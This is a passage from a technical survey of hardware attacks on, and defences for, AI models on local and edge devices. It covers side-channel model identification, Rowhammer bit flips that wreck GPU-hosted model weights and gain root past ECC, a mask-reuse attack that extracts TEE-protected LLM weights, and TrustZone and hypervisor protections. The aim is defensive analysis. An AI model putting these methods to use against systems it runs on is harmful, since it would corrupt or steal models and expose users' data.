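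Knowing which model the victim runs can also make another attack possible, as it did with LeftoverLocals. If the model is open and the victim hasn't changed its weights, the attacker can download them.

For a private model, identifying the architecture is only a starting point for theft. *EZClone* (2023), which describes another attack on GPUs, divides model theft into recovering the architecture and recovering the weights. Methods for the second step usually assume that the attacker has completed the first. Many models share an architecture, and because they perform the same operations on different numbers, their timings and memory use can look almost identical. A hospital's privately trained ResNet-50 might look just like the public version, although the weights the hospital would want to protect are different.

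Identifying a model also takes far less information than copying its weights. Picking one model from 20 takes fewer than 5 bits, while an 8-billion-weight language model takes up about 128 billion bits at two bytes per weight. Even a malicious program that could already read those weights would need more than 230 days to send them through MC³ at its top speed.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, who works on recovering weights from neural networks, concludes that side channels have often revealed models' architectures, but that none can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of them. Rakin published this assessment, *Spilling the Neural Tea*, in April 2026 on Computer Architecture Today, a blog run by the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Researchers have recovered the weights of simple networks on embedded devices, using physical measurements that need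 access to the hardware.

Rakin thinks a thief should aim instead for functional equivalence, a copy with different weights that gives the same answers on the inputs the thief cares about. The thief would start with the right architecture and train it to imitate the victim. Side channels might help by revealing general facts about the weights, such as how many are zero or how many bits each one uses. Training the copy may also require some of the victim's training data, which usually stays private.

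## Rowhammer on GPUs: changing another program's model

Rowhammer lets one program change another's model, while the attacks described so far only let it learn about the model. By repeatedly accessing its own memory, the attacker's program can flip bits in another program's memory nearby. Researchers at the University of Toronto first did this on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025, when one flipped bit made image-recognition models wrong almost every time. In August 2026 they got past the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as a defence and took control of the whole computer. Both results come from workstation cards. Phones and embedded modules mostly use a different type of memory, LPDDR. Other researchers have flipped bits in LPDDR, but they didn't target an AI model.

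### How one program flips another's bits

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory system refreshes every row many times a second. Each access to a row makes cells in the neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program accesses the row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips.

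Process isolation doesn't prevent Rowhammer, because the attacker accesses only its own memory. The electrical disturbance can still affect neighbouring rows that belong to other programs.

The attacker can't choose which bits flip, because only unusually weak memory cells are vulnerable. It therefore searches its own memory for weak cells, frees the block that contains one, and relies on the system to allocate that block to the victim.

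Modern memory chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it.

### Why one bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction M:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M ÷ 1,024)

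For a weight of 0.5, E is 14 (01110 in binary) and M is 0. Flipping the top bit of E gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The same flip turns 0.01 into about 655. Flipping the lowest bit of M only changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

A neural network multiplies its weights by its inputs and adds up the results. One enormous weight can dominate the sum, leaving later layers to work from a meaningless number.

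Local models often store their weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers to save memory. An integer has no exponent, so one bit flip changes it by at most half its range. But these formats also store scaling factors, often as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and a flip in one of those would distort a whole group of weights. The Toronto experiments tested only floating-point models.

### GPUHammer: breaking image-recognition models

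*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrates an attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attacker was an ordinary program that shared the card with the victim by taking turns (time slicing), and both programs' data stayed in the card's memory between turns. The card's error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs small memory errors, was off.

The researchers tested four memory banks (sections of a memory chip) for 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. They used four of these bits to attack five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight and cut the models' accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two changed a bit in the fraction part of a weight and shifted accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

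These figures are the worst damage in 50 attempts per model, each on a different random weight. With one of the two harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. Models with 32-bit weights escaped serious damage because no flip landed on a weight's top exponent bit. That may have been luck, since the attacker had only eight flips to work with.

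The experiment also depended on the victim using RAPIDS, a memory manager that reuses freed memory immediately, which let the attacker predict where the victim's weights would go. NVIDIA's standard allocation function waits longer before reusing memory, and Lin and colleagues left that case for future work.

This attack breaks a model but doesn't let the attacker choose its outputs. The owner would probably notice that nearly every answer was wrong, and reloading the weights from disk would repair them until the attacker flipped bits again. A camera whose output nobody checks could stay broken for much longer. Earlier research used bit flips to plant backdoors, which make a model malfunction only when its input contains a hidden trigger, but GPUHammer didn't attempt this.

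### GPUThor: getting past error correction

Turning on ECC, which stores extra check bits with the data, stopped GPUHammer. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) deduced from the pattern of errors that the A6000 keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, enough to correct only one flipped bit in each 16-byte block.

| Flipped bits in one block | Response of ECC | Effect |
|---|---|---|
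| One | Corrects it | The program continues normally |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it | Every program on the GPU stops, and the GPU needs a reset |
| Three | Can treat them as one flip and change a fourth bit | The program continues with wrong data |

GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte, so two flips were very unlikely to fall in the same block. GPUThor directs more of its accesses at the rows that cause the flips. With ECC off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Across the four banks tested on each card, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three.

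The researchers could turn ECC on only for their own A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, which goes beyond what the researchers tested. On the A6000, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error across four banks, or about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each uncorrectable error stops everything running on the GPU, so an attacker could keep a shared chatbot unavailable without changing its weights.

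To take over the computer, the attacker targets the GPU's page tables, the maps that determine which physical memory each GPU program can reach. Three attacks earlier in 2026 had done this with ECC off. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only if the IOMMU, which checks the GPU's access to main memory, was disabled. The Toronto team's *GPUBreach* (2026) worked with it enabled. In each case, a flipped bit makes a page-table entry refer to the wrong place, which lets the attacker rewrite other entries and reach the computer's main memory.

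With ECC on, the silent error gave the attacker root access even with the IOMMU enabled. The uncorrectable errors were harder to use because the driver responds to them by shutting down every program on the GPU. But the shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker needed less than one to gain root. This attack worked only with the IOMMU disabled, and 26 of the 94 errors were in suitable places.

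Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The attacker also had the GPU to itself, which made the memory layout predictable. The attack would probably be less reliable on a PC where a browser and a chatbot keep allocating and freeing GPU memory.

A program with root access can read or rewrite the user's conversations and any model that the operating system can reach, so a fault in one memory cell can end up exposing both. Lin and colleagues didn't use GPUThor to alter a model, however.

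### How NVIDIA's advice changed

In July 2025, NVIDIA told customers to enable ECC. In its notice, it said the Toronto researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026), which was correct for GPUHammer.

NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, a few days before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, summarised it for its system administrators. A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now as one of several layers of defence. It also advises administrators to enable the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and review who shares each GPU. For work that needs more assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products.

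NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root access. This is true of the attack that uses uncorrectable errors, but the attack that uses a silent error worked with both ECC and the IOMMU enabled. The A6000 had only one silent error for every 94 uncorrectable errors. Following the new advice therefore makes a takeover slower and more likely to crash the GPU first, but does not rule it out.

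### How far this reaches edge devices

The results apply most directly to an on-site server or workstation with one of the four cards that runs programs from several suppliers. For other devices, the evidence depends on the type of memory.

| Memory | Typical devices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | Workstation cards, some gaming laptops | Flips on four workstation cards, none on a laptop RTX 3080 |
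| GDDR6X | Some desktop graphics cards | No flips on an RTX 4090 |
| DDR4 and DDR5 | PCs and servers, for programs on the CPU | Flips on many DDR4 chips and some DDR5 modules |
| LPDDR | Phones and embedded modules | Flips on phones, but no attack on a model |

Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor worked on the laptop RTX 3080. GPUThor also failed on several newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4, a low-power card suited to small servers. The researchers tested about 1 GB of memory on each of the newer cards and suggest that their chips may have a different built-in defence. These results are reassuring, but they don't prove the cards are safe, because a different attack might still work.

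A model that runs on a PC's processor keeps its weights in ordinary main memory, where Rowhammer has a longer history. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) cites a 2022 study that found bit flips in every recent DDR4 chip it tested. *TFL* (2026) notes that the first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one module in ten, but a later one, Phoenix, flipped bits reliably.

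The GPUHammer paper by Lin and colleagues also describes two attacks that flipped bits on phones. Drammer (2016) gave an attacker higher privileges on mobile devices, and Grand Pwning Unit (2018) used a phone's built-in GPU to flip bits in the LPDDR3 memory it shared with the processor. The paper cites laboratory tests in which LPDDR4 bits flipped after about 4,800 accesses to a row, compared with 10,000 for DDR4. The A6000 needed at least 12,300. LPDDR4 cells therefore seem easier to disturb, but the laboratory tests used special equipment. An app would have to reach the same access rate despite the phone's caches and get past the chip's own defence.

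The CPU and GPU share memory on phones and Jetson modules, so an attacker's program running only on the CPU might be able to damage a model on the GPU. This is an inference from the hardware design, and neither Toronto paper tested Jetson. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's 2025 advice to enable ECC also covered Jetson products. The advice is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that Rowhammer can flip bits in Jetson memory.

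### Error correction and monitoring

ECC is still worth enabling on cards that support it. It stops single flips, the only kind GPUHammer produced, and turns most double flips into a visible crash. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the card's memory. A clinic that relies on accurate image recognition would probably accept those overheads.

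Some newer GPUs have ECC inside the memory chips. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the H100 and RTX 5090 were unaffected by GPUHammer for this reason, but neither paper tested those cards. The researchers expect such ECC to make attacks harder but not impossible, because several flips in one block can defeat it too.

An administrator can watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean an attack is under way. But the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a silent error doesn't trigger the GPU's procedure for retiring faulty rows. Ordinary programs can also read the count, which helps an attacker find weak memory. A more complete fix would need new hardware, with either stronger ECC or memory that counts accesses to each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip.

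### Keeping programs apart in memory

Rowhammer affects only nearby rows, so the system could protect programs from each other by leaving unused rows between their data or giving each program its own region of the memory chip. Researchers have built such defences for CPUs, and Lin and colleagues think they could work on GPUs if NVIDIA's driver supported them. NVIDIA's hardware partitions (MIG) also separate users' memory and should prevent this kind of tampering, although Lin and colleagues didn't test them.

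The software has to know which rows are physically close together. Memory makers don't publish this, and row numbers may not reflect physical distance. On the GPUThor cards, flips appeared up to 15 row numbers away from the row that caused them, so a gap of one or two rows would be too small. Page tables need the same protection as programs' data, because separating the chatbot from the note-taking app achieves little if the page tables sit beside an attacker's memory.

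Unpredictable memory placement is a weaker alternative. If the driver changed the layout each time a program started, the attacker would have to search for weak cells again. That would have been a serious obstacle when an attack on page tables took 22 hours on the A6000, but GPUThor reduced this to about a minute with ECC off.

### Checking the weights

Software can also detect changed weights by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights in a layer, when the model loads and recalculating it from time to time. A single bit flip changes the checksum, and the software can then reload the layer from disk. Verifying the model file's digital signature at start-up won't detect the flip, because Rowhammer alters the copy in memory and leaves the file intact.

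Checking a language model's weights should add only modest overhead. Generating each token typically requires reading nearly all the weights, so one full check moves about as much data as generating one more token. Checking every 100 tokens would add roughly 1% to the memory traffic. A camera could check its model's weights between images.

Lin and colleagues mention checksums as a possible defence but didn't test them against their attack. Even with checksums, the model can still give wrong answers between a flip and the next check, which matters more for a vehicle than for a chatbot. Checksums on the weights also miss flips in the user's input, the model's intermediate results and the page tables. An attacker who gains root through the page tables can switch the checks off.

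## Arm TrustZone: running all or part of a model in a secure world

A defence against an attacker with root access has to keep the model out of the operating system's reach. On phones this usually means TrustZone, the trusted execution environment (TEE) that Arm has built into its phone processors since 2004. Two recent projects from Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran whole language models inside TrustZone, using the device's AI accelerator, and slowed text generation by only a few percent. They mainly hide the model's weights from the device's owner. A hostile operating system can often still read the user's conversation, and TrustZone doesn't stop cache attacks.

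### Two worlds on one chip

TrustZone divides a device into a normal world and a secure world. Android or Linux runs in the normal world with the ordinary apps. The secure world has its own small operating system and a few trusted programs, such as one that stores encryption keys. A processor core changes worlds by calling the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip.

The secure world can access all memory, but the normal world can't access secure memory. *TZ-LLM* describes the hardware that enforces this. One controller protects up to eight regions of memory, each of which must be contiguous, and stops normal-world devices from copying data out of them. A second controller decides which world can operate each device.

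Phone makers normally fix the secure memory regions when the device starts and keep them small. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a typical size of 16 to 64 MB, which is plenty for encryption keys.

### Why a language model fits badly

Llama 3.1 8B needs about 7.5 GB for its weights at one byte each. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was already using 8.83 GB just after startup. Permanently reserving another 8 GB would leave almost nothing for other apps.

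The secure world could instead borrow memory when the user asks a question, but the operating system would first have to move other programs' data to create a contiguous block of memory. On a development board with half its memory in use, this took 6.4 seconds for 8 GB, compared with 0.6 seconds for an ordinary allocation that could use scattered pages.

Models also run more slowly in the secure world, because phones assign their neural processor (NPU) to the normal world and the model has to run on the CPU instead. On the same board, the CPU took 30 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, while the NPU took 1.9 seconds.

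Moving the NPU driver into the secure world would solve this but enlarge the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. *TZ-LLM* estimates that one such driver, with the parts of Linux it depends on, has more than 60,000 lines of code. The project's secure operating system has 17,000. A bug in the added code could expose the phone's encryption keys as well as the model.

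### The maker's model and the user's text

Like most on-device defences, the system in *TZ-LLM* protects the company that made the model by hiding the weights and any intermediate results that would help someone steal them. TrustZone suits this because the weights can stay encrypted in storage and be decrypted only in secure memory.

Prompts and answers are harder to protect because prompts start in the normal world and answers return to it. Wu and colleagues tried to protect both, but they acknowledge that they can't when the request comes from an ordinary app. A compromised operating system can read the prompt before it enters the secure world and the answer after it leaves. Both are safe only if the request comes from another program in the secure world, but chatbots are normally ordinary apps.

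The secure world adds little protection against a malicious note-taking app. An uncompromised operating system already keeps the app out of the chatbot's memory, and if the app has taken over the operating system, it can read the conversation from the chatbot's window.

The secure world protects the data a model keeps while it works, including the KV cache, which holds what the model has computed about the conversation so far. Both projects also clear secure memory before returning it to the normal world, so the next program can't read leftover data. But this doesn't clear copies of a prompt that the chatbot app has made in its own memory, like those Ibrahim and colleagues found.

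### What the two worlds still share

The secure world runs on the same processor cores as the normal world and uses the same caches. *ARMageddon* (2015) showed that an ordinary program can detect activity in the secure world, using a Prime+Probe attack on an Alcatel One Touch Pop 2 phone. The attacker requested a signature from the secure world using an encryption key, and a valid key left a different pattern in the cache from an invalid one.

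This reveals very little, and the attacker might have learned the same thing by timing the whole request, but it shows that TrustZone's memory protection doesn't cover the cache. Samsung's Galaxy S6 clears the cache whenever the processor enters or leaves the secure world, which would defeat an attacker who checks the cache only once, after the secure program has run. According to *ARMageddon*, the attack still works there if the attacker measures the cache repeatedly while the secure program is running.

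These attacks work better on some Arm chips than on others. *AutoLock* (Green, Irazoqui and colleagues, 2017) describes an undocumented feature in some Arm processors that makes it harder for a program on one core to push out cached data that another core is using, and shows that an attacker can compensate for it. Both studies are old, so current phones may be easier or harder to attack than they suggest.

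The Flush+Reload attack on the embedding table needs a shared model file, so it would not work against a language model in the secure world, but Prime+Probe might still reveal something about the lookups. Neither Shanghai project tried to prevent this, because both exclude side channels from their threat models.

The system in *TZ-LLM* also gives the operating system two new signals, how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. These could reveal the model's architecture but not its weights. Loading dummy data and running dummy jobs would hide both signals but slow the system somewhat. An ordinary app that uses the NPU might also detect the model's jobs by timing its own, as Kim and colleagues did on desktop GPUs.

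Ordinary programs also still compete with the secure model for memory. Benchmark programs ran up to 6.7% slower while the secure model was processing a prompt than they did beside an unprotected model already in memory. Much of the slowdown came from moving data to make room. An app could perhaps use such a slowdown to tell when someone starts a conversation, but no one has shown that it could learn more.

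*TENNOR* (2026) states that TEEs, including TrustZone, do not defend against most kinds of side-channel attack. One remedy is data-oblivious programming, which means writing software so that its memory accesses never depend on secret data. For the embedding table, this means the slow full-table read discussed earlier.

### Running the whole model inside

*TZ-LLM* deals with the memory problem by loading the model in stages. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so the system can prepare each layer's weights before they are needed. While the NPU works on one layer, the CPU makes room for the next and decrypts it. The secure region grows at one end as layers arrive and later shrinks from the same end, so it stays one contiguous block of memory.

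To use the NPU, the researchers split its driver in two. About 1,000 lines in the secure world start the model's jobs and collect the results, while the normal world keeps the code for scheduling and power. Before each secure job, the secure part does three things in order:

1. It blocks the normal world from controlling the NPU.
2. It waits for any job already running to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to secure memory.

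If the last step came earlier, a job from the normal world could copy the weights out.

Wu and colleagues run the model's software in the secure world but keep its weights in ordinary memory that a small hypervisor hides from the main operating system. The hypervisor can hide any page, so the memory doesn't have to be contiguous, and allocating 8 GB takes about 0.6 seconds. Switching the NPU between worlds takes 0.2 milliseconds, and while the secure world is using it, the NPU can access only the hidden memory.

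| | *TZ-LLM* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Orange Pi 5 Plus board, 16 GB | NanoPC-T6 board, 16 GB |
| Largest model | Llama 3 8B, 7.9 GB | Llama 3.1 8B, 7.5 GB |
| Wait for the first token, compared with a simple CPU-only TrustZone design | 76% to 91% shorter | About one-seventh as long on average, with no weights cached |
| Writing speed, compared with no protection | 1.3% to 4.9% slower | 0.6% to 6.3% slower |
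| Trusted code written for the project | About 2,300 lines | About 12,800 lines |

The code counts aren't directly comparable. The first leaves out llama.cpp, which the researchers moved into the secure world almost unchanged, while the second includes all the software that runs the model. Both leave out the secure operating system.

The wait for an answer can still be noticeable. With the simple design, Llama 3 8B would need almost three minutes to load and process a 512-token prompt on the Orange Pi. Based on the figures in *TZ-LLM*, its improvements would cut this to about 15 seconds. For short prompts, most of the wait comes from reading the weights from storage, which took 3.3 seconds for 8 GB on the NanoPC. Keeping some weights in secure memory between prompts shortens the wait.

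The two projects differ on whether to use a hypervisor. *TZ-LLM* rejects one because the extra address checks slow down ordinary apps all the time, by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst in its tests. It also points out that a hypervisor's page tables don't stop devices from copying memory. Wu and colleagues measured a similar average slowdown of 2.5%, but their system turns the checks off when no one is using the model. It also controls the separate tables that limit what memory devices can reach. Their design makes memory easier to share, but the security of the weights then depends on about 4,500 lines of additional privileged code.

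Both boards resemble a phone much more closely than the desktop PCs in most of the attack experiments. An app developer still couldn't put either system on a phone without help from the phone's manufacturer, which controls what runs in the secure world. NPU software is another obstacle. The manufacturer's NPU software for the NanoPC was closed, so Wu and colleagues relied on a volunteer project that had worked out how to program the chip.

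### Sending disguised work to the GPU

Another approach keeps only part of the model in the TEE. The simplest version protects a few sensitive layers and leaves the rest outside, where anyone who controls the device can copy them. An attacker may be able to fill in the missing layers using a similar public model.

More elaborate systems put all the large calculations on the GPU but disguise them. TransLinkGuard, for example, stores some weights in a shuffled order and keeps that order secret inside the TEE. The GPU gives the right result only if the TEE shuffles the input to match. An attacker could work out the order by comparing the input before and after shuffling, so the TEE adds random numbers, called a mask, to the input before shuffling it.

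The TEE can remove the mask's effect afterwards because the GPU's calculation is linear. If W is the weights, x the real input and r the mask, then

W(x + r) − Wr = Wx

Suppose a tiny layer takes two numbers, a and b, and returns 2a + b and 3b. For the input (4, 5), the correct result is (13, 15). The TEE chooses the mask (7, 2) and sends the GPU the sum, (11, 7). The GPU returns (29, 21). The TEE already knows that the layer turns the mask into (16, 6), so it subtracts that and gets (13, 15). The GPU has seen only (11, 7), which could have come from any input. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so that a random mask hides the input completely.)

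Computing Wr is difficult because each new mask requires the TEE to do the same large multiplication that it was meant to offload to the GPU. Saini and colleagues measured the delay for Llama 3 8B with a 128-token prompt. The first token took 187 seconds with new masks and 3.6 seconds with masks built from a small stored set.

### Why reused masks fail

The faster method stores a few secret masks, ten in the main tests, along with their effects. For each calculation, the TEE multiplies the stored masks by random amounts and adds them together to make a new mask, then combines the stored effects in the same way. The new mask looks different each time, but every one is a mixture of the same stored masks, and this shared structure exposes them to an attacker.

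To see the flaw in the simplest case, suppose there is one stored mask and every mask after shuffling is a multiple of (7, 2). An attacker who controls the operating system sends the TEE an input of zeros and gets back the mask alone, such as (21, 6), which reveals the ratio. For any later output (p, q), the attacker calculates 2p − 7q. The mask cancels out because 2 × 7 equals 7 × 2.

Next, the attacker sends (1, 0). The calculation gives 2 if the TEE left the 1 in first place and −7 if the TEE moved it to second place, so the attacker learns the secret order without knowing how large the mask was.

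The full attack works the same way with more numbers. For Llama 3 8B, it needs about ten inputs of zeros to learn the pattern of the masks, then one input for each of the 14,336 positions. Saini and colleagues recovered the secret order for one layer in 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-weight model took 101 minutes. The attack always succeeded once it had as many samples as there were stored masks. Storing more masks, or mixing a random selection of them each time, only slowed the attack.

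The copied model scored the same as the original on a set of maths problems. It also ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 under protection, because it no longer needed the TEE.

A system could avoid the flaw by preparing masks in advance and using each one only once. But at four bytes per number, the masks and their effects for Llama 3 8B would take about 2.4 MB per token, so a gigabyte would hold enough for only about 420 tokens.

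Saini and colleagues measured speed on a server with an NVIDIA A100 GPU and SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, rather than on a TrustZone device, and ran the attacks on simulated versions of the protection systems. Their version of TransLinkGuard used stored masks because they argue that generating new ones would be impractical in any real system. The flaw is mathematical, so it would apply equally on a phone, where the smaller secure memory gives designers even more reason to use stored masks. But the attacker has to choose the TEE's inputs and see what it sends to the GPU, which a device's owner might manage but an ordinary app could not.

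The same weakness affects systems that check the GPU's results. Soter hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs so that the TEE can detect tampering. It builds these tests from ten stored examples. An attacker who compares several batches can find the pattern the tests share, answer them correctly and falsify the other results. The checks might still catch Rowhammer damage caused by an ordinary app, because a badly changed weight would probably spoil the test answers too.

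### VECODI: protecting a model on a microcontroller

Many sensors and appliances have a microcontroller with too little memory to hold a single photo. Some of these chips have their own version of TrustZone, in which the secure world can change which memory is secure while the device is running. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses this to run a model outside the secure world while preventing other software from reading the model.

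They tested a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board, which has one 110 MHz processor core, 192 KB of normal memory and 64 KB of secure memory. Their image-recognition model took up 76 KB, so it wouldn't have fitted in the secure world. They encrypted its last three layers, about half of the model, and left the rest readable. (The system can also encrypt a whole model.)

Between uses, the secure world marks the model's code and decrypted layers as secure, so no other software can access them. When a valid request arrives, the secure world turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to another task. It makes the model's memory accessible and runs the model in the normal world. With one core and no interrupts, no other program can run until the model finishes. The secure world then erases the working data and locks the memory again.

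This added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1.16 seconds. Signing the result, so that someone else can check which model produced it, took another 230 milliseconds. The functions added to the secure world came to 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 for a design that put the model's software there. A bug in the model's software could still leak the model, but not the device's keys.

VECODI also protects the user better than the phone systems do, because the protected code reads the sensor itself. A camera can output the model's result without exposing the image to the normal world. The model's maker can also limit the number of requests, which makes it harder to copy the model by collecting its outputs.

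If the device restarts while the model is unlocked, decrypted weights could remain in normal memory, a gap that resembles LeftoverLocals. Kiri and colleagues propose erasing that memory at start-up.

They don't aim to prevent side-channel attacks, but turning off interrupts removes much of the opportunity for them, because a co-resident program can't take measurements during the run. The program can still see how long the run lasted. With interrupts off, the device can't respond to anything else for more than a second. That would be fine for a sensor that takes a reading every minute, but not for a controller that may have to stop a motor. Kiri and colleagues suggest a way to allow interrupts while still proving that the model ran correctly. Other code could then run while the weights were accessible, unless the secure world locked them again at every interruption.

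## ASGARD: a protected virtual machine for models on Arm devices

A protected virtual machine can hide a model from Android or Linux and still run the chip maker's own accelerator software, which TrustZone's small secure operating system cannot run. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an Arm development board with a neural processor (NPU). Six small models ran between 1.4% faster and 6.1% slower than they did without protection. The weights stay hidden even if an attacker controls the main operating system. But the design doesn't address cache attacks or memory contention, and only one virtual machine can use the NPU at a time.

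### Two maps instead of one

Process isolation depends on a map that the operating system controls. A hypervisor adds a second map. The operating system in each virtual machine still controls the first, but its results are no longer real physical addresses. The hypervisor's map converts them:

program's address → virtual machine's address → physical address

An operating system can write anything into the first map and still reach only the pages that the second map gives its virtual machine.

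Accelerators, cameras and network chips bypass the processor's memory map. The IOMMU checks their memory access instead, so it needs a matching map. The hypervisor has to control both maps, and every device that can read memory has to be behind an IOMMU.

Android's standard hypervisor, pKVM, gives each page of memory one owner at a time, which is the main operating system, a virtual machine or the hypervisor itself. The main operating system still controls when each virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, which keeps the hypervisor small.

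Suppose a malicious note-taking app wants the weights of a model in a protected virtual machine.

1. The app tries to read the weights directly. Android's map gives the app no route to them, so the read fails.
2. The app exploits a bug, takes over Android and adds the weights' page to Android's map. The processor checks the hypervisor's map, finds that Android has no access to the page, and blocks the read.
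3. The app tells the Wi-Fi chip to copy the page. The IOMMU blocks the copy.
4. The app tries to change the IOMMU's settings. The hypervisor took ownership of them at start-up, so this fails too.
5. The app makes Android reclaim the page. The hypervisor allows this but erases the page first.

Ordinary process isolation is enough for the first step. The virtual machine makes a difference only once the attacker has taken over Android.

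### Why the researchers rejected TrustZone

Moon and colleagues found a different fault in each of four earlier designs. DarkneTZ runs a model's last layers in the secure world, on the CPU, and leaves the other layers exposed. ShadowNet disguises the layers it sends to the accelerator, which slows every exchange. GPUReplay adds a minimal GPU driver to the secure world that can only replay jobs recorded beforehand. StrongBox lets both worlds use the GPU but requires changes to the secure monitor, which manufacturers normally keep closed.

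The ASGARD paper attributes most of these faults to two features of TrustZone. Manufacturers usually assign accelerators to the normal world, and the secure world's specialised operating system can't run drivers written for Linux or Android. A virtual machine can run Linux, so the manufacturer's closed-source driver works inside it unchanged.

### Handing over the NPU

A driver and an NPU communicate in three ways. The driver writes commands to the NPU's registers, the NPU reads and writes memory, and the NPU sends interrupts to signal the processor. ASGARD connects all three to the virtual machine. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole access to the registers and allows the NPU, but no other device, to access the virtual machine's memory. Android still receives the interrupts first and passes them to the virtual machine.

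The driver is also written to control the NPU's power and clock speed. ASGARD gives it fake addresses for those functions, so its commands do nothing, and Android keeps the real controls. Android also manages power for the IOMMU. Moving that code into the hypervisor would have added about 13,000 lines, more than doubling its size.

This arrangement is safe only if Android can't disable the IOMMU while the NPU keeps running. On the tested chip, they share a power supply, so turning one off turns off the other, but other chips may differ. The Android Open Source Project's *AVF architecture* warns that when the main operating system manages an IOMMU, the hardware has to prevent that operating system from bypassing the checks, for example after a reset.

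Whenever the NPU is reassigned, the hypervisor resets it to clear its registers. The researchers also disabled the NPU's optional internal memory, so no weights could remain there. Acquiring or releasing the NPU took a few hundredths of a millisecond.

ASGARD also protects the model before it runs. The virtual machine starts only if the device's start-up software is still locked and the model's maker has signed the virtual machine's software. The maker's server checks that it is communicating with a genuine virtual machine before sending the model. The virtual machine then encrypts the model for storage, so a thief who copies the file can't use it.

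### Fewer switches, and what they save

Many models include operations that the NPU can't perform. Each time the NPU reaches one, it interrupts the processor to hand over the work. The interrupt has to pass from Android to the virtual machine and back, which took about 3.7 times as long as an interrupt without protection.

ASGARD reduces interruptions by reordering the work. An object-detection model may split into several branches, each containing a step that only the CPU can do. Software normally finishes one branch before starting the next, so the NPU stops repeatedly. ASGARD runs the NPU's part of every branch first, then does the CPU steps together. This works only for steps that don't depend on each other's results.

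Moon and colleagues used a Khadas Edge2 board with a Rockchip RK3588S chip, running Android 13. They gave the virtual machine one processor core and 512 MB of memory. The table shows how many times each model had to leave the virtual machine to handle NPU interrupts, and how its speed compares with that of the same model running unprotected.

| Model | Task | Exits, normal order | Exits, new order | Slowdown, normal order | Slowdown, new order |
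|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | Image classification | 1 | 1 | 1.4% | Unchanged |
| InceptionV3 | Image classification | 10 | 10 | 2.6% | Unchanged |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | Object detection | 13 | 2 | 3.5% | 1.4% faster |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | Object detection | 18 | 10 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | Text understanding | 26 | 16 | 15.2% | 6.1% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | Text generation | 38 | 20 | 33.9% | 3.3% |

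SSD-MobileNetV1 probably ran faster with protection because only the protected version used the new order. An unprotected model might benefit from it too. The new order didn't increase peak memory use in any of the four models it helped.

In a separate test that included handing over the NPU, MobileNetV1 was 2.0% slower than without protection. The researchers' version of ShadowNet took 4.3 times as long as ASGARD. These times leave out the cost of passing data between Android and the virtual machine. This omission favours ShadowNet, which switches more often, but it also slightly understates ASGARD's slowdown in use.

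The tested models are much smaller than those behind chatbots. Each run took less than 20 milliseconds, and among the models whose memory use the paper charts, the largest needed about 55 MB. Llama 3.1 8B would need about 15 times as much memory as the whole virtual machine had. Android also has to reserve all of the virtual machine's memory while the NPU is assigned to that machine, so a large model would leave less memory for other apps.

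The effect on a chatbot's speed is harder to predict. Most language models run their layers one after another, which leaves few independent steps to group together. But each layer takes longer than in these small models, so an interruption of the same length would matter less.

### What ASGARD trusts and what it excludes

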